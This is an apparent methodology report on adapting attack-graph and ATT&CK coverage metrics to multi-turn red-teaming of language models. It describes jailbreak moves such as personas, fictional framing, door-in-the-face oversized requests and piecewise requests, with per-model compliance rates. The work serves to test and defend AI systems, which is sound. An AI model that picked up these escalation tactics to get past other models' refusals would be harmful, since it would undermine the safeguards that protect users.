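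Idika and Bhargava reject the whole procedure. They argue that CVSS-type ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the differences between them, so multiplying the ratings has no sound meaning. They also consider real probabilities infeasible to obtain. They return to counting exploits, which at least gives a lower bound on the work an attacker must do.

Defenders of probabilistic scores concede much of this. Homer and colleagues say that true probabilities are "virtually impossible to obtain", but argue that a model with a clear meaning is still useful because an analyst who gets a strange result can trace it to a bad input or assumption and correct it. Wang, Islam and colleagues provide such a meaning by defining an exploit's score as the fraction of all attackers who can, and will, use it once its preconditions hold. Someone could at least measure this fraction in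 principle, although it mixes attackers' skills with their preferences.

The reply works better for some decisions than for others. Under these rules, making an exploit harder can never raise the attacker's overall chance of success, so the model will get the direction of a change right even with poor inputs. But poor inputs can change which of two repairs appears to help more. In the earlier example, the route scored at 0.4 looks more urgent than the one scored at 0.3. If the true chance of the second step in the 0.4 route is 0.3 instead of 0.5, that route scores only 0.24 and the order reverses.

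There is little evidence from real intrusions. Homer and colleagues tried their model on data from production systems. Matthews and colleagues checked theirs against published calculations and timed it on three realistic networks of 10 to 15 hosts. These tests are useful, but agreement between two calculations can't show that either one predicts what attackers will do. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2012 study by Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson that used actual attacks and found that CVSS-based scores correlated with the time it took to compromise a system. That supports using CVSS for rough ranking, but it doesn't show that an exploit with a score of 0.71 works 71% of the time.

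Wang, Jajodia and colleagues also explain that better validation is hard to obtain because it would require representative records of both the attacks and the full configurations of the networks attacked.

### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need

The scores so far all depend on known flaws. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) criticises ordinary attack graphs for having no mechanism for unknown attacks, and describes them as essentially a blocklist of known bad behaviour. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the defenders know about it. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues propose a metric called k-zero-day safety, which counts how many different zero-days an attacker would need rather than estimating how likely they are.

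The calculation starts by assuming that every service open to the network has an undiscovered flaw. An attacker can exploit this imaginary flaw if the service is running, the attacker already has a foothold on some host, and that host can connect to the service. Success gives the attacker whatever privileges the service has. The software adds these imaginary exploits to the ordinary attack graph and looks for the path to the goal that uses the fewest distinct unknown flaws:

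k = the minimum, over all paths to the goal, of the number of distinct unknown flaws on the path

Known flaws don't count toward k, so k is 0 if they alone are enough for the attack to succeed. Two attacks on the same software count once, because one secret flaw would work for both.

The main example depends on that last rule. A company has a public server that runs a website and a remote-login service. An internal server, which outsiders can't reach directly, runs the same login software. Neither has any known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph shows no way in, however the administrator configures logins on the public server. If that server accepts logins from anywhere, an attacker can use one secret flaw in the login software to take over the public server and then the internal one, so k = 1. If the administrator restricts logins to certain addresses, the attacker also needs a flaw in the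 software that enforces the restriction, or in the website or the firewall, so k = 2.

Running different web software on three parallel web servers doesn't raise k if an attacker needs only one of them. Adding a backup copy of a file server can leave k at 2, lower it to 1 or raise it to 3, depending on where the copy is and what can connect to it. Needing several unknown flaws doesn't guarantee safety, since Stuxnet, the worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four.

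Finding the exact value of k is NP-hard, although checking whether a network meets a small fixed threshold is much easier. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, object that the method assumes someone has already generated the complete attack graph. The method also treats all unknown flaws as equally likely, and in 2013 its inventors had not yet tested it in the field.

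Computing the metric requires knowing where flaws could be, even if the flaws themselves are unknown. Other models of unknown attacks have the same limit. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) represents an unknown flaw as one more edge between hosts already in the graph. The simulations in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) hide some nodes from the defender, for example a quarter of them, while the attacker sees everything. The defence policies did worse, but the hidden nodes still came from a graph the researchers had drawn.

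### What carries over to conversations

The weakest-attacker score transfers well to conversational red teaming. A failure that anyone with an ordinary chat window can cause is more serious than one that also requires control of the system prompt, and testers know which kind of access they used. Shortest path also has a natural equivalent, the fewest turns in which testers have made the model fail. The number of paths is less useful because it depends on how testers label the moves. Splitting "role-play" into two moves that both work doubles the number of successful paths that use role-play once.

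Conversational testing has the advantage that testers can measure how likely each step is to succeed instead of estimating it from a severity rating. They can replay a conversation up to a given state, try the next move 100 times and count how often it works. Repeated trials can also test the rule that a path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities. If two steps succeed 80% and 50% of the time, the whole path should succeed about 40% of the time. If full conversations succeed only 25% of the time, over enough trials to rule out chance, the recorded states omit something that affects success, such as what the model said two turns earlier.

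These measurements still apply only to the model, judge and wording of each move that were tested. They don't estimate the fraction of real attackers who would succeed, because testers don't know what real attackers will try. Pooling results from different wordings can also be badly misleading. If half the wordings of a move always work and the other half never do, the average success rate is 50%, and the OR rule predicts that ten tries will almost certainly include a success. But a tester who picks one wording at random and repeats it in ten fresh conversations has only a 50% chance of any success.

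Whether a first step counts as shared depends on how the tester runs the test. With the numbers from the earlier example, a tester who starts a new conversation for each route attempts the 0.8 step again each time, so the answer is 0.58. A tester who saves the conversation after that step and tries both continuations from there gets 0.55. If the tester tries both routes in sequence in one conversation, neither figure is reliable, because the failed attempt stays in the context and may change the model's response to the next one.

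k-zero-day safety is much harder to transfer. On a network, the goal sits behind a known arrangement of services and connections, and the metric counts the barriers in between. A chat model has no such layout. An unknown move might take a conversation from the opening turn straight to a harmful answer, which would make k equal to 1 for every goal that known moves can't already reach. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues describe a similar collapse on networks: if every host might have a malicious insider, no network is even 1-zero-day safe, and the score no longer helps anyone choose a defence.

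A useful version for dialogue would need a precisely defined goal and a list of separate safeguards an attacker must defeat to reach it. For an AI agent that can make payments, the safeguards might be a filter on incoming messages, the model's refusal and a permission check in ordinary software. Testers would also need evidence about which safeguards could fail together. If the filter is a copy of the same language model, a single unknown trick might get past both the filter and the refusal, so the two should count as one barrier, like two servers that run the same login software.

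## How network security reports coverage and where the figures mislead

Path scores estimate how exposed a network is, while coverage figures measure how much of it someone has examined or can defend. Security teams calculate coverage against at least three reference sets: the hosts on the network, the attack paths through it, and the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. Suppose a team scans every host in the three-host network. A penetration tester, someone hired to break in with permission, then takes over the web server and uses it to take over the database.

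| Reference set | What the team examined | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 3 of 3 scanned | 100% |
| Direct attack paths to the database | 1 of 2 exercised | 50% |
| ATT&CK techniques | 2 of 227 used | About 1% |

All three figures are correct. Host coverage is calculated from the inventory, so a server missing from the inventory doesn't affect the figure. Path coverage needs an attack graph, because without one a penetration tester can list the paths they tried but doesn't know the total number of paths. Technique coverage has a ready-made total that everyone can share, which helps explain why it is popular and why most of the research is about it.

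### Tactics, techniques and procedures

ATT&CK records what real attackers have done, at three main levels. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, define a tactic as the attacker's goal, a technique as the method of achieving it, and a procedure as the specific step-by-step implementation. For example, "privilege escalation" (gaining more rights on a machine) is a tactic. One technique for it is "access token manipulation" (tampering with the data that determines what a program may do). One procedure for that technique is the criminal group FIN6's use of a feature in a particular hacking tool.

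Some techniques have sub-techniques. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the current version for company networks. Nobody can count the procedures, since attackers can always write a new one.

The two usual formulas are:

technique coverage = techniques covered ÷ all techniques in the catalogue

tactic coverage = techniques covered within a tactic ÷ all techniques in that tactic

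Rahman and Williams illustrate tactic coverage with a catalogue of two tactics. One contains techniques A and C, and the other contains only B. A security control that works against A and B covers 50% of the first tactic and 100% of the second, for a mean of 75%. Its technique coverage is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Some publications instead count a tactic as covered if at least one of its techniques is covered, which would give 100%.

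"Covered" also means different things in different contexts. A technique counts as covered by a security control if the control helps against it, by a detection product if at least one rule is labeled with it, and by a penetration tester if they tried it at least once.

### What detection products cover

Endpoint detection products monitor individual machines for signs of attack, largely using rules. A rule is a search pattern, such as a certain program starting with certain options, and the analyst who writes it usually labels it with one or more ATT&CK techniques. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines the rules of three commercial products and of Sigma, a crowdsourced collection, as of October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques.

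| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Technique coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

All four had at least one rule for 13 or 14 of the 14 tactics, so a vendor that counted a tactic as covered if it had any rule could claim 93% coverage or more.

Extra rules often cover techniques that already have many. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique. Many rules also have little practical value, because they produce too many false alarms or detect something minor. When Virkud and colleagues kept only the rules that the vendor had rated as high risk, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black doesn't publish risk ratings, but keeping only its high-severity rules lowered its coverage much less, from 55% to 46%.

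None of the commercial products covered 53 of the techniques. Three of the researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions of these techniques and its advice on detecting them, and agreed on the likely reasons:

| Likely reason for having no rule | Techniques |
|---|---|
| No effective way to detect it | 21 |
| It targets systems other than the monitored machines | 13 |
| Detection depends on the customer's own software | 9 |
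| ATT&CK's advice on detection is too vague | 9 |
| It takes place on third-party sites such as social media | 8 |
| Detection requires tracing a chain of events | 4 |
| It involves hardware or firmware | 3 |
| It involves removable media | 3 |
| It depends on human behaviour | 1 |
| Unknown | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 53 because some techniques are counted under several reasons. These reasons are the researchers' interpretation of the catalogue, and the vendors may have had others. Still, many of the gaps are sensible. An attacker who studies a company's social media pages leaves no trace on the company's machines, so no endpoint rule could detect this. A vendor that aimed for 100% coverage would have to write rules that flood its customers with false alarms. A coverage report would be more informative if it listed the techniques that are out of scope, gave the reason for each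 and removed them from the denominator.

### One test standing for a whole category

MITRE, the US non-profit organisation behind ATT&CK, also runs public evaluations of endpoint products. In each round its staff re-create the attacks of one or two known groups on a small test network and record how each product responds at every step. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, analysed about 16,400 detections from four rounds, the latest in 2022. Their basic measure is visibility:

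visibility = steps for which the product recorded any data ÷ all steps

Visibility is an easy standard to meet, because a product can record a step without raising an alarm. The same formula gives a technique's visibility if its steps are pooled across all products.

In the 2020 round, every product recorded the technique "Archive Collected Data", in which an attacker packs up stolen files before sending them out. In the 2022 round, only one of 30 did. Average visibility was about 80% in both rounds, so the products had not simply got worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that the two rounds used different procedures for the same technique, and that techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring coverage. This is their most extreme case, but such a large fall is hard to explain in any other way. MITRE warns in its guidelines against assuming that detecting one way of performing a technique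 is enough.

Moves in a conversation are categories at least as broad as techniques. A tester who sends one role-play message, gets a refusal and marks role-play as covered overstates coverage in the same way as a vendor that claims its product covers file archiving because it detects one method. Testers can reduce the problem by recording how many distinct versions of each move they tried, although no number of versions would exhaust the category.

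Counting steps separately also ignores how they depend on each other. Shen and colleagues rebuilt the 2022 attacks as graphs, with an edge wherever one step depended on another. In one attack, a product that missed the loading of a certain malicious file would lose the connection between the setup and everything that followed, while missing the loading of another would break no connection. Visibility counts both steps equally. Of the 30 products, 25 recorded enough to keep the attacks connected on the types of machine they supported.

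MITRE also tested whether products would block attacks, using four separate tests cut from one connected attack. In three of the four, between 55% and 73% of products blocked the attack, compared with 95% in two longer scenarios. Shen and colleagues suggest the products lacked necessary context from the earlier steps. But some of the shorter tests also used stealthier methods, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The same question arises whenever conversational testers try a move in a fresh chat and assume the result holds in the middle of a long one.

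Some testing companies now report on whole paths. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, describes a programme by the British company SE Labs that follows complete attack chains. The programme distinguishes products that stop an attack early from those that raise an alarm but let the attacker continue. SE Labs expects to publish the first results in January 2027.

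### Inconsistent labels

Technique coverage can be compared across products only if vendors label the same behaviour the same way. To check whether they do, Virkud and colleagues looked for specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that at least two of the commercial products had rules for, and found 37.

- The products agreed on 37 of the 296 technique labels attached to these threats, or 12.5%.
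- For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products had a single label in common.
- For one threat, the labels matched completely.
- All three products had rules for nine of the threats, and agreed on 4 of 141 labels, or 2.8%.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency, because a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. The researchers' comparisons of individual rules are better evidence. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for suspicious uses of the same network lookup tool, and the rules were identical except that Splunk's included one extra option. Elastic labelled its rule as command and control, in which an attacker directs a machine remotely, while Splunk labelled its rule as exfiltration, the theft of data. An analyst could therefore reach different conclusions about the attacker's goal from the same event, depending on which product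 the company had bought.

Both labels were reasonable, since ATT&CK's categories overlap. One MITRE employee told the researchers that such differences in labeling might even be a good thing. Virkud and colleagues accept this when experienced analysts use ATT&CK to explain an alert, but not when anyone uses it to calculate coverage. The three commercial products together covered 138 techniques, or 72%, but some of the apparent gain from buying a second product may come only from different labels on similar rules.

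Labels can also be incomplete or wrong. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied the Sigma collection, where nothing checks the labels on new rules. Of 3,110 rules, 348 (11.2%) named a tactic but no technique. These rules can raise tactic coverage without adding to technique coverage. Another 34% named a technique but no sub-technique, although sub-techniques existed. One rule for failed attempts to access a Windows service database carried the label "Application Window Discovery", which is a different behaviour.

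Red teams should expect similar disagreements. If a tester meets a refusal and then asks again in the voice of a fictional character, one colleague might record the turn as adopting a persona and another as rewording after a refusal. Two teams could therefore report different coverage of moves from identical conversations, and their figures for transitions would differ more because each transition depends on two labels. As a simple check, two people can independently label the same sample of conversations and publish how often they agree.

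### Coverage that decays unnoticed

A rule can keep its label while detecting less over time. When a rule produces too many false alarms, analysts usually add an exclusion, which is an instruction to ignore specific activity, such as that of a legitimate backup program. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced these exclusions through nine years of changes to the Sigma rules. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and withdrew them in 304. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years.

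One of the rules watches for programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies, which ransomware does just before it encrypts files. The rule accumulated 27 exclusions, and 24 remain. In October 2022 the maintainers exempted everything in the standard program folders and left a comment asking users to replace that exemption with the exact applications they run. The broad exemption remained three and a half years later, and anyone who copies the rule copies it too. The exemption doesn't change technique coverage, because the rule still has its label.

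Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because they remove the alerts that would prompt somebody to review them. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. They also found that 84 of the 329 technique labels in use appeared on only one rule, so no other rule with the same label covered what an exclusion left out. Maintainers were no quicker to withdraw those exclusions than others.

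Most exclusions were probably sensible when they were added, and not all of them help an attacker. About a third of the exclusions that name a file location would require the attacker to gain special privileges first, but 64% could be met by any program with the right filename. The study is limited because Sigma is a public collection, and companies may adjust its rules before using them. The researchers also used a program to identify exclusions, and about 83% of those it flagged were correct in a sample that one researcher checked by hand.

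The catalogue also changes. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April version split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Elastic's customer guide to updating labels, *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, notes that Stealth reuses the old tactic's identification number, so an old label can look valid while pointing to a narrower category. The number of techniques has also grown. Carbon Black's 105 techniques were 55% of the 191 in the 2022 catalogue, but would be only 46% of today's 227 even if all of them still existed as separate techniques.

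Language models change faster than most networks. A developer may update the model, its system prompt or its safeguards after testers try a path, so each entry in the record of tested paths needs a date and a system version. Changes to the judge are easier to overlook. If testers set an automated judge to ignore a type of response because it caused false alarms, the paths still count as tested, but the judge will miss some real failures on them. Something similar happens when an analyst adds an exclusion to a rule.

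### Coverage as a marketing target

Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, and 12 of the advertisements were about results in MITRE's evaluations. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often chose products by advertised coverage, and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

Vendors can raise their coverage figure by choosing a convenient unit. Shen and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's claim of 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of the 2020 evaluation. Those steps contained 174 substeps, of which CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 and raised an alarm for 64. Its coverage was therefore 100% by steps, 87% by substeps recorded and 37% by substeps that raised an alarm. MITRE publishes the detailed results, which allowed the researchers to check the claim, but offers little interpretation of them.

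Vendors can also choose not to be scored, because the tests are voluntary. Poireault reports that the number of participants in MITRE's main evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, with Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks among those that publicly withdrew. A MITRE executive conceded that the organisation may have made the 2025 test too hard. The withdrawals don't show that any vendor was avoiding a bad score.

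There is some evidence that vendors don't deliberately inflate their coverage. The vendors of the three commercial products had a strong incentive to do so, yet they left about half of ATT&CK uncovered and rated many of their own rules as low priority. Virkud and colleagues don't think the vendors were negligent. When they showed one vendor their results, its marketing staff welcomed the findings as a counterweight to the emphasis on coverage in analysts' reports.

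If buyers or regulators compared AI developers by conversational coverage, red teams would face the same pressure. The quickest way to raise the figure would be to try every easy path once and skip the paths that take a skilled tester an afternoon. Publishing the number of attempts on each path, along with the denominator, would make this much easier to spot.

### Coverage as a planning tool

ATT&CK coverage is more defensible as a guide to what to do next, because a shared list helps a team notice what it has neglected. MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as a "common language" for defence based on known threats, and its guidelines advise against treating the techniques as a checklist.

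Rahman and Williams used coverage to plan which security controls an organisation should adopt first. They took 298 controls from a US government standard and an existing mapping of which controls help against which ATT&CK techniques. Only 101 of the controls helped against any technique. A set of 20 helped against 134 of the 188 techniques then in the catalogue, and the researchers recommend that organisations with no controls in place start with those 20. The mapping doesn't show whether a control stops a technique or merely hinders it, so it would be wrong to call an organisation with those 20 controls 71% protected. But the mapping is good enough for deciding where to start, which requires only a rough ranking.

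Planners also rely mainly on the gaps, which tend to be more reliable than the entries marked as covered. Testing a technique nobody has tried is likely to produce new information, whereas a covered technique may have had only one weak test. Gaps can mislead too, since a general rule with a different label may already detect the behaviour, but that mistake leads to a little duplicated work rather than a missing defence.

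Planning from a catalogue works only for the attacks it contains. ATT&CK includes only behaviour that people have observed and repeatedly verified, so new methods are missing until somebody documents them. Catalogues of attacks on language models have the same limitation. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the most common misconception they encounter is that ATT&CK lists every attack technique.

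## Representing a conversation as a graph

The nodes of a network attack graph represent parts of the network, such as a web server that an intruder either controls or doesn't. A conversation has no parts of that kind, so testers must decide what a node stands for before they can draw the graph. Their decision limits what the graph can show as tested.

### What a node can stand for

The most complete choice is the whole conversation so far. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, write the history of a conversation up to turn *i* as a sequence of user messages *u* and model replies *m*:

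hᵢ = ⟨u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂, …, uᵢ, mᵢ⟩

A graph with one node per conversation history loses no information, but it is useless for measuring coverage. Two conversations that differ by a single word are at different nodes and can never reach the same node later, so testers will almost never see a node twice. A usable graph has to treat many histories as the same node, so whoever builds it has to decide which differences between histories to ignore.

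One option is to make each move a node. With eight moves, this gives eight nodes and 64 edges, which is easy to draw and explain. However, the graph ignores the model's side of the conversation. A persona the model accepted and one it rejected are the same node, although the tester's chances of success are very different.

The nodes can also be individual questions, as in C3LLM, a method for certifying conversational risk. Testers can then repeat a path word for word, but the graph contains only the questions on the list, not other wordings of them.

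Software can also choose the nodes. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) convert the text of each conversation so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar texts close together. They group the embeddings of 500 harmless conversations into two, four or eight clusters and treat each cluster as a node, so nobody has to write a list of moves. But the researchers don't claim that the clusters match any category a person would recognise. That is acceptable for calculating a lower bound on safety, which is their purpose, but it is a serious drawback in a coverage report, because a developer who reads that nobody has tested the step from cluster 3 to cluster 7 has no idea what to try.

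The remaining option is a state that combines the tester's last move with a grade for the model's response. People can read it, and it records both sides of the conversation.

### A graph of moves with a layer for progress

Liu, Hou and Sui (2025), in *Let the Bees Find the Weak Spots*, start from a graph of moves, which they call strategies, and show what it lacks. Their nodes are an opening request and a set of strategies, any of which can follow any other. Each edge has a weight, which is a score for how harmful the model's response is after that step. For a path *p* of *T* steps, the score is:

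S_T = w(pref(p, T), e_T)

Here e_T is the last edge, pref(p, T) is everything before it, and *w* is the scoring function. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold *a*.

In this formula, *w* depends on the earlier path as well as the edge, whereas each edge in an ordinary weighted graph has one fixed weight. For example, the edge from "persona" to "direct request" might score high after one opening and zero after another. A tester who marks that edge as tested has therefore tested it only after one particular history.

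Liu, Hou and Sui add a progress level to get fixed edges. A function compresses any history into a whole number from 0 to *a*, and each node becomes a pair (*v*, *s*) of the current strategy and the progress so far. An edge leads from (*v*, *s*) to (*u*, *s′*) if the attacker can add strategy *u* to some history that ends at *v* with progress *s* and reach progress *s′*. The attack succeeds when it reaches any node at level *a*. With *n* strategies, the graph has *n* × (*a* + 1) such nodes, arranged in layers.

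The researchers describe this as turning dependence on history into static transitions. It does so only if the progress level captures everything in the history that matters. Under the definition, an edge exists if *some* history produces the step, and different edges can rely on different histories. Suppose a model plays along with a persona after a harmless question and then grants a direct request. Suppose it also plays along with the persona after the user claims a professional need, but then refuses the direct request. Both conversations pass through the node (persona, 1). The layered graph therefore contains a path from "professional need" through "persona" to success, even though the model refuses when a conversation follows that path.

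Like a network graph that assumes monotonicity, the layered graph keeps every real path but adds some false ones. False paths do little harm when the graph is used as a list of things to test, because a tester who tries one soon finds that it is false. But they mean the graph is not an accurate record of which whole conversations lead to failure.

### Eight moves, three grades and five turns

A small example makes the sizes concrete. Suppose a team uses eight moves:

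- a direct request
- the same request in indirect wording
- an oversized request, for much more than the tester wants
- a request for one part of the whole
- a harmless question on the same subject
- a persona
- a fictional setting
- a claimed professional need

Any of them can open the conversation, and any can follow any other, including itself. (Real lists also contain moves such as rewording after a refusal, which can't come first.)

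The judge grades each reply as a refusal, partial compliance, or full compliance. Partial compliance means that the model went along without supplying the harmful content the tester wants, and full compliance means that it supplied that content. The judge compares the reply with the goal of the whole conversation, so a helpful answer to a harmless question counts as partial compliance. The conversation ends at full compliance or after five attacker turns.

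A state is the last move plus the grade of the reply:

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| States | 8 moves × 3 grades | 24 |
| States that end the conversation | 8 moves × full compliance | 8 |
| States that continue | 8 moves × 2 other grades | 16 |
| Choices a tester can face after the opening turn | 16 states × 8 next moves | 128 |
| Possible transitions after the opening turn | 128 choices × 3 grades | 384 |

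One path through this graph is:

start → (harmless question, partial) → (direct request, refusal) → (persona, partial) → (part of the whole, full)

This is nearly a layered graph with three progress levels, except that the grade describes only the latest reply, while a progress level can summarise everything before it.

Scores finer than three grades seem to add little. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, a paper on automated multi-turn attacks, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored replies from 0 to 100 and checked how well the scores predicted success later in the same conversation. On one benchmark, later success was two to five times as likely once a reply scored above the lowest band (0 to 20), but higher scores made little further difference. A randomly chosen turn that led to later success had a higher score than a randomly chosen turn that didn't 59% to 70% of the time. On a second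 benchmark, this figure was about 50%, no better than guessing.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the attacker's own rules decided which conversations continued and the target models date from 2024. Still, it makes it hard to treat a progress level as a distance to the goal. The judge's accuracy matters most in deciding whether the target model has started to engage.

The tester chooses the move in each transition, but the model's reply determines the grade. To examine what follows (oversized request, partial), a tester first has to get a partial reply to an oversized request. If the model gives one 2% of the time, the tester needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model never gives one, nobody can test the 24 transitions that leave that state, and a long run of refusals can't prove whether such replies are rare or impossible. If a model refused everything,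 testers could observe only 64 of the 384 transitions, those from one refusal to another.

### Which network assumptions fail

The first attack graph assumption to fail in a conversation is monotonicity, which holds that an attacker never loses access already gained. An intruder whose exploit fails normally keeps the access they had before, but a failed attempt in a conversation stays in the text that the model reads before writing its next reply, so it can affect whether later attempts succeed.

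Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on nine commercial models. Each model received a large request designed to draw a refusal, followed by a smaller version of the same request. The smaller requests asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution, which is far from dangerous, but the models often refused them too. Jordan used 60 of these requests, ran each one ten times per condition, and compared the results with asking for the smaller thing directly. Four of the nine models:

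| Model | Complied when asked directly | After a larger request it was meant to refuse | After answering a harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

Asking for too much first almost eliminated the user's chance of getting Gemini 3.1 Pro to comply with a smaller request, but more than doubled that chance with Claude Opus 5. The change for GPT-5 mini is small enough to be random variation. Even asking the harmless question first lowered compliance on all nine models. Under monotonicity, an extra step can't lower the chance of success, but here it usually did.

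These results come from one family of opinion questions. Jordan repeated the test with requests, mostly for usable content, that the models had refused on public benchmarks. No model became significantly more compliant, and Claude Opus 5 became less compliant. A tester therefore can't assume that the effect will have the same direction for another kind of request or another model.

For openly harmful requests, *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports a much larger gap. Its attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time on average after five turns, but only 6.64% of the time when the model's first reply was a refusal. Much of this gap could be due to the requests themselves, since a model is likely to refuse the worst ones at first and keep refusing them. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids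 this problem by keeping the final message fixed and inserting a refusal into the earlier conversation. Compliance fell regardless of where the refusal appeared.

Information the model has disclosed stays disclosed, even if the model refuses every later request. Testers who save the conversation at every state can return to any earlier one, so the set of states they can use only grows. An ordinary user with a single conversation can make it unusable for further attempts, but can always start another.

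Without monotonicity, two of the pruning methods for network graphs are no longer guaranteed to work. Testers can't safely drop a path just because a shorter one reaches the same goal, since a step that looks unnecessary may be the reason the longer path works. They also can't show that a limit of five turns is deep enough, so they should report the limit as a budget choice.

The second assumption is that an edge either exists or doesn't, but a language model can refuse a message and then answer the identical message a minute later. Each of the 128 choices in the example therefore has a probability for each of the three grades, and one attempt reveals very little about those probabilities. If a move has a 10% chance of succeeding, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time.

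Mathematicians call a system of this kind a Markov decision process. Somebody chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference, which is a strong assumption.

The third is a closed list of exploits. A network tool's library is incomplete too, but its entries are specific exploits, while moves are loose categories that people invent. Liu, Hou and Sui took their strategies from earlier papers and community collections, so their graph covers roughly what others had already published. The eight moves above are also incomplete. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) lists five ways risk builds up over a conversation. One of these, planting misleading policy-like text early on that the model later relies on, fits none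 of the eight labels. A ninth label, "other", would at least show how often testers use moves outside the list.

Finally, a scanner can check which version of a program a server is running, but the state of a conversation depends on how a judge grades a reply. In one conversation that Novikova and colleagues print, the judge declared the attack a success but gave the reply a risk score of only 35 out of 100. A wrong grade also does more damage in a graph than in a success rate, because it puts the conversation in the wrong state and corrupts the transitions into and out of that state. If a judge gets 90% of grades right and its errors are independent, only 81% of the recorded transitions between two graded replies will have both grades right.

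### Checking whether a state records enough

A state summary is adequate if, once testers know the state and the next move, the earlier history doesn't change the chances of each grade:

P(next grade | state, next move, history) = P(next grade | state, next move)

Testers can check this directly:

1. Pick a state and find two conversations that reached it by different routes.
2. Restore each conversation to that point.
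3. Send the same next message, word for word, many times from each.
4. Compare how often each grade comes back.

The wording has to be identical, or the effect of a different message will be mistaken for the effect of a different history. The number of repetitions needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), telling a 20% success rate from a 40% one takes about 80 repetitions from each history, and telling 20% from 30% takes about 290.

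At 80 repetitions from each of two histories, checking all 128 choices would take 20,480 messages, and about six of the checks would raise false alarms. Testers would do better to check the few states that most of their successful conversations pass through. Even then, passing the check is weak evidence, because it compares only the histories that testers picked.

Jordan's study makes almost exactly this comparison. The oversized request concerned the same subject as the later request in some conversations and a different subject in others. Under the example's labels, all of these conversations are in the state (oversized request, refusal) when the model refuses. Yet on Claude Opus 5, the related request raised later compliance by 36.5 percentage points over asking directly, while the unrelated one raised it by 16.8. Compliance was higher after the related request than after the unrelated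 one on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. So the state should not be treated as a full description of the conversation, because it omits whether the refused request was about the same subject as the later one.

Testers can repair a state that fails the check by adding the missing fact to it. Mishra and colleagues suggest three candidates in their design for a system that monitors whole conversations:

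- how far the subject has drifted from where the conversation began;
- how much sensitive information the model has disclosed in total;
- whether the model has been refusing less often as the conversation goes on.

The second matters most for attacks that build up harmful content from parts that look harmless on their own. Each reply may get a low harm grade, so a state that holds only the latest grade would never show that the combined content is harmful.

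Every addition makes the graph harder to test. If each of these three signals had three levels, the 24 states would become 648, and the 384 transitions would become as many as 279,936. A team that can run only a few thousand conversations would see most of those transitions once or never. It would describe each state more accurately but have almost no evidence about any of them. The sensible approach is to start with a coarse state and split it only where a check shows the split is needed.

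### How much of the history matters

A conversation graph is useful only if history affects which attacks succeed. Otherwise, using a persona would be as likely to succeed after a refusal as after a harmless question, and the table of 384 transitions would shrink to one row of 24 probabilities. Some researchers have argued that multi-turn attacks succeed mostly because the attacker gets more tries, which would mean history matters little.

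Most of the evidence for including history in the state comes from Li and colleagues, who built a framework called STAR to study how a model's behaviour changes over a conversation. They kept the final message fixed and changed the turns before it. Reordering or truncating the earlier turns substantially reduced compliance. Keeping only the last two turns produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, which suggests that a middle turn without its context can hinder the attack. A state that records only the last move and grade can't represent any of these effects.

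In another test, on a small Llama 3 model, Li and colleagues removed the conversation history and sent each message on its own. This reduced the failure rate by 25.5%, more than removing any other component did. They take the drop as proof that failures depend on accumulated history, but most of the failures still occurred without it.

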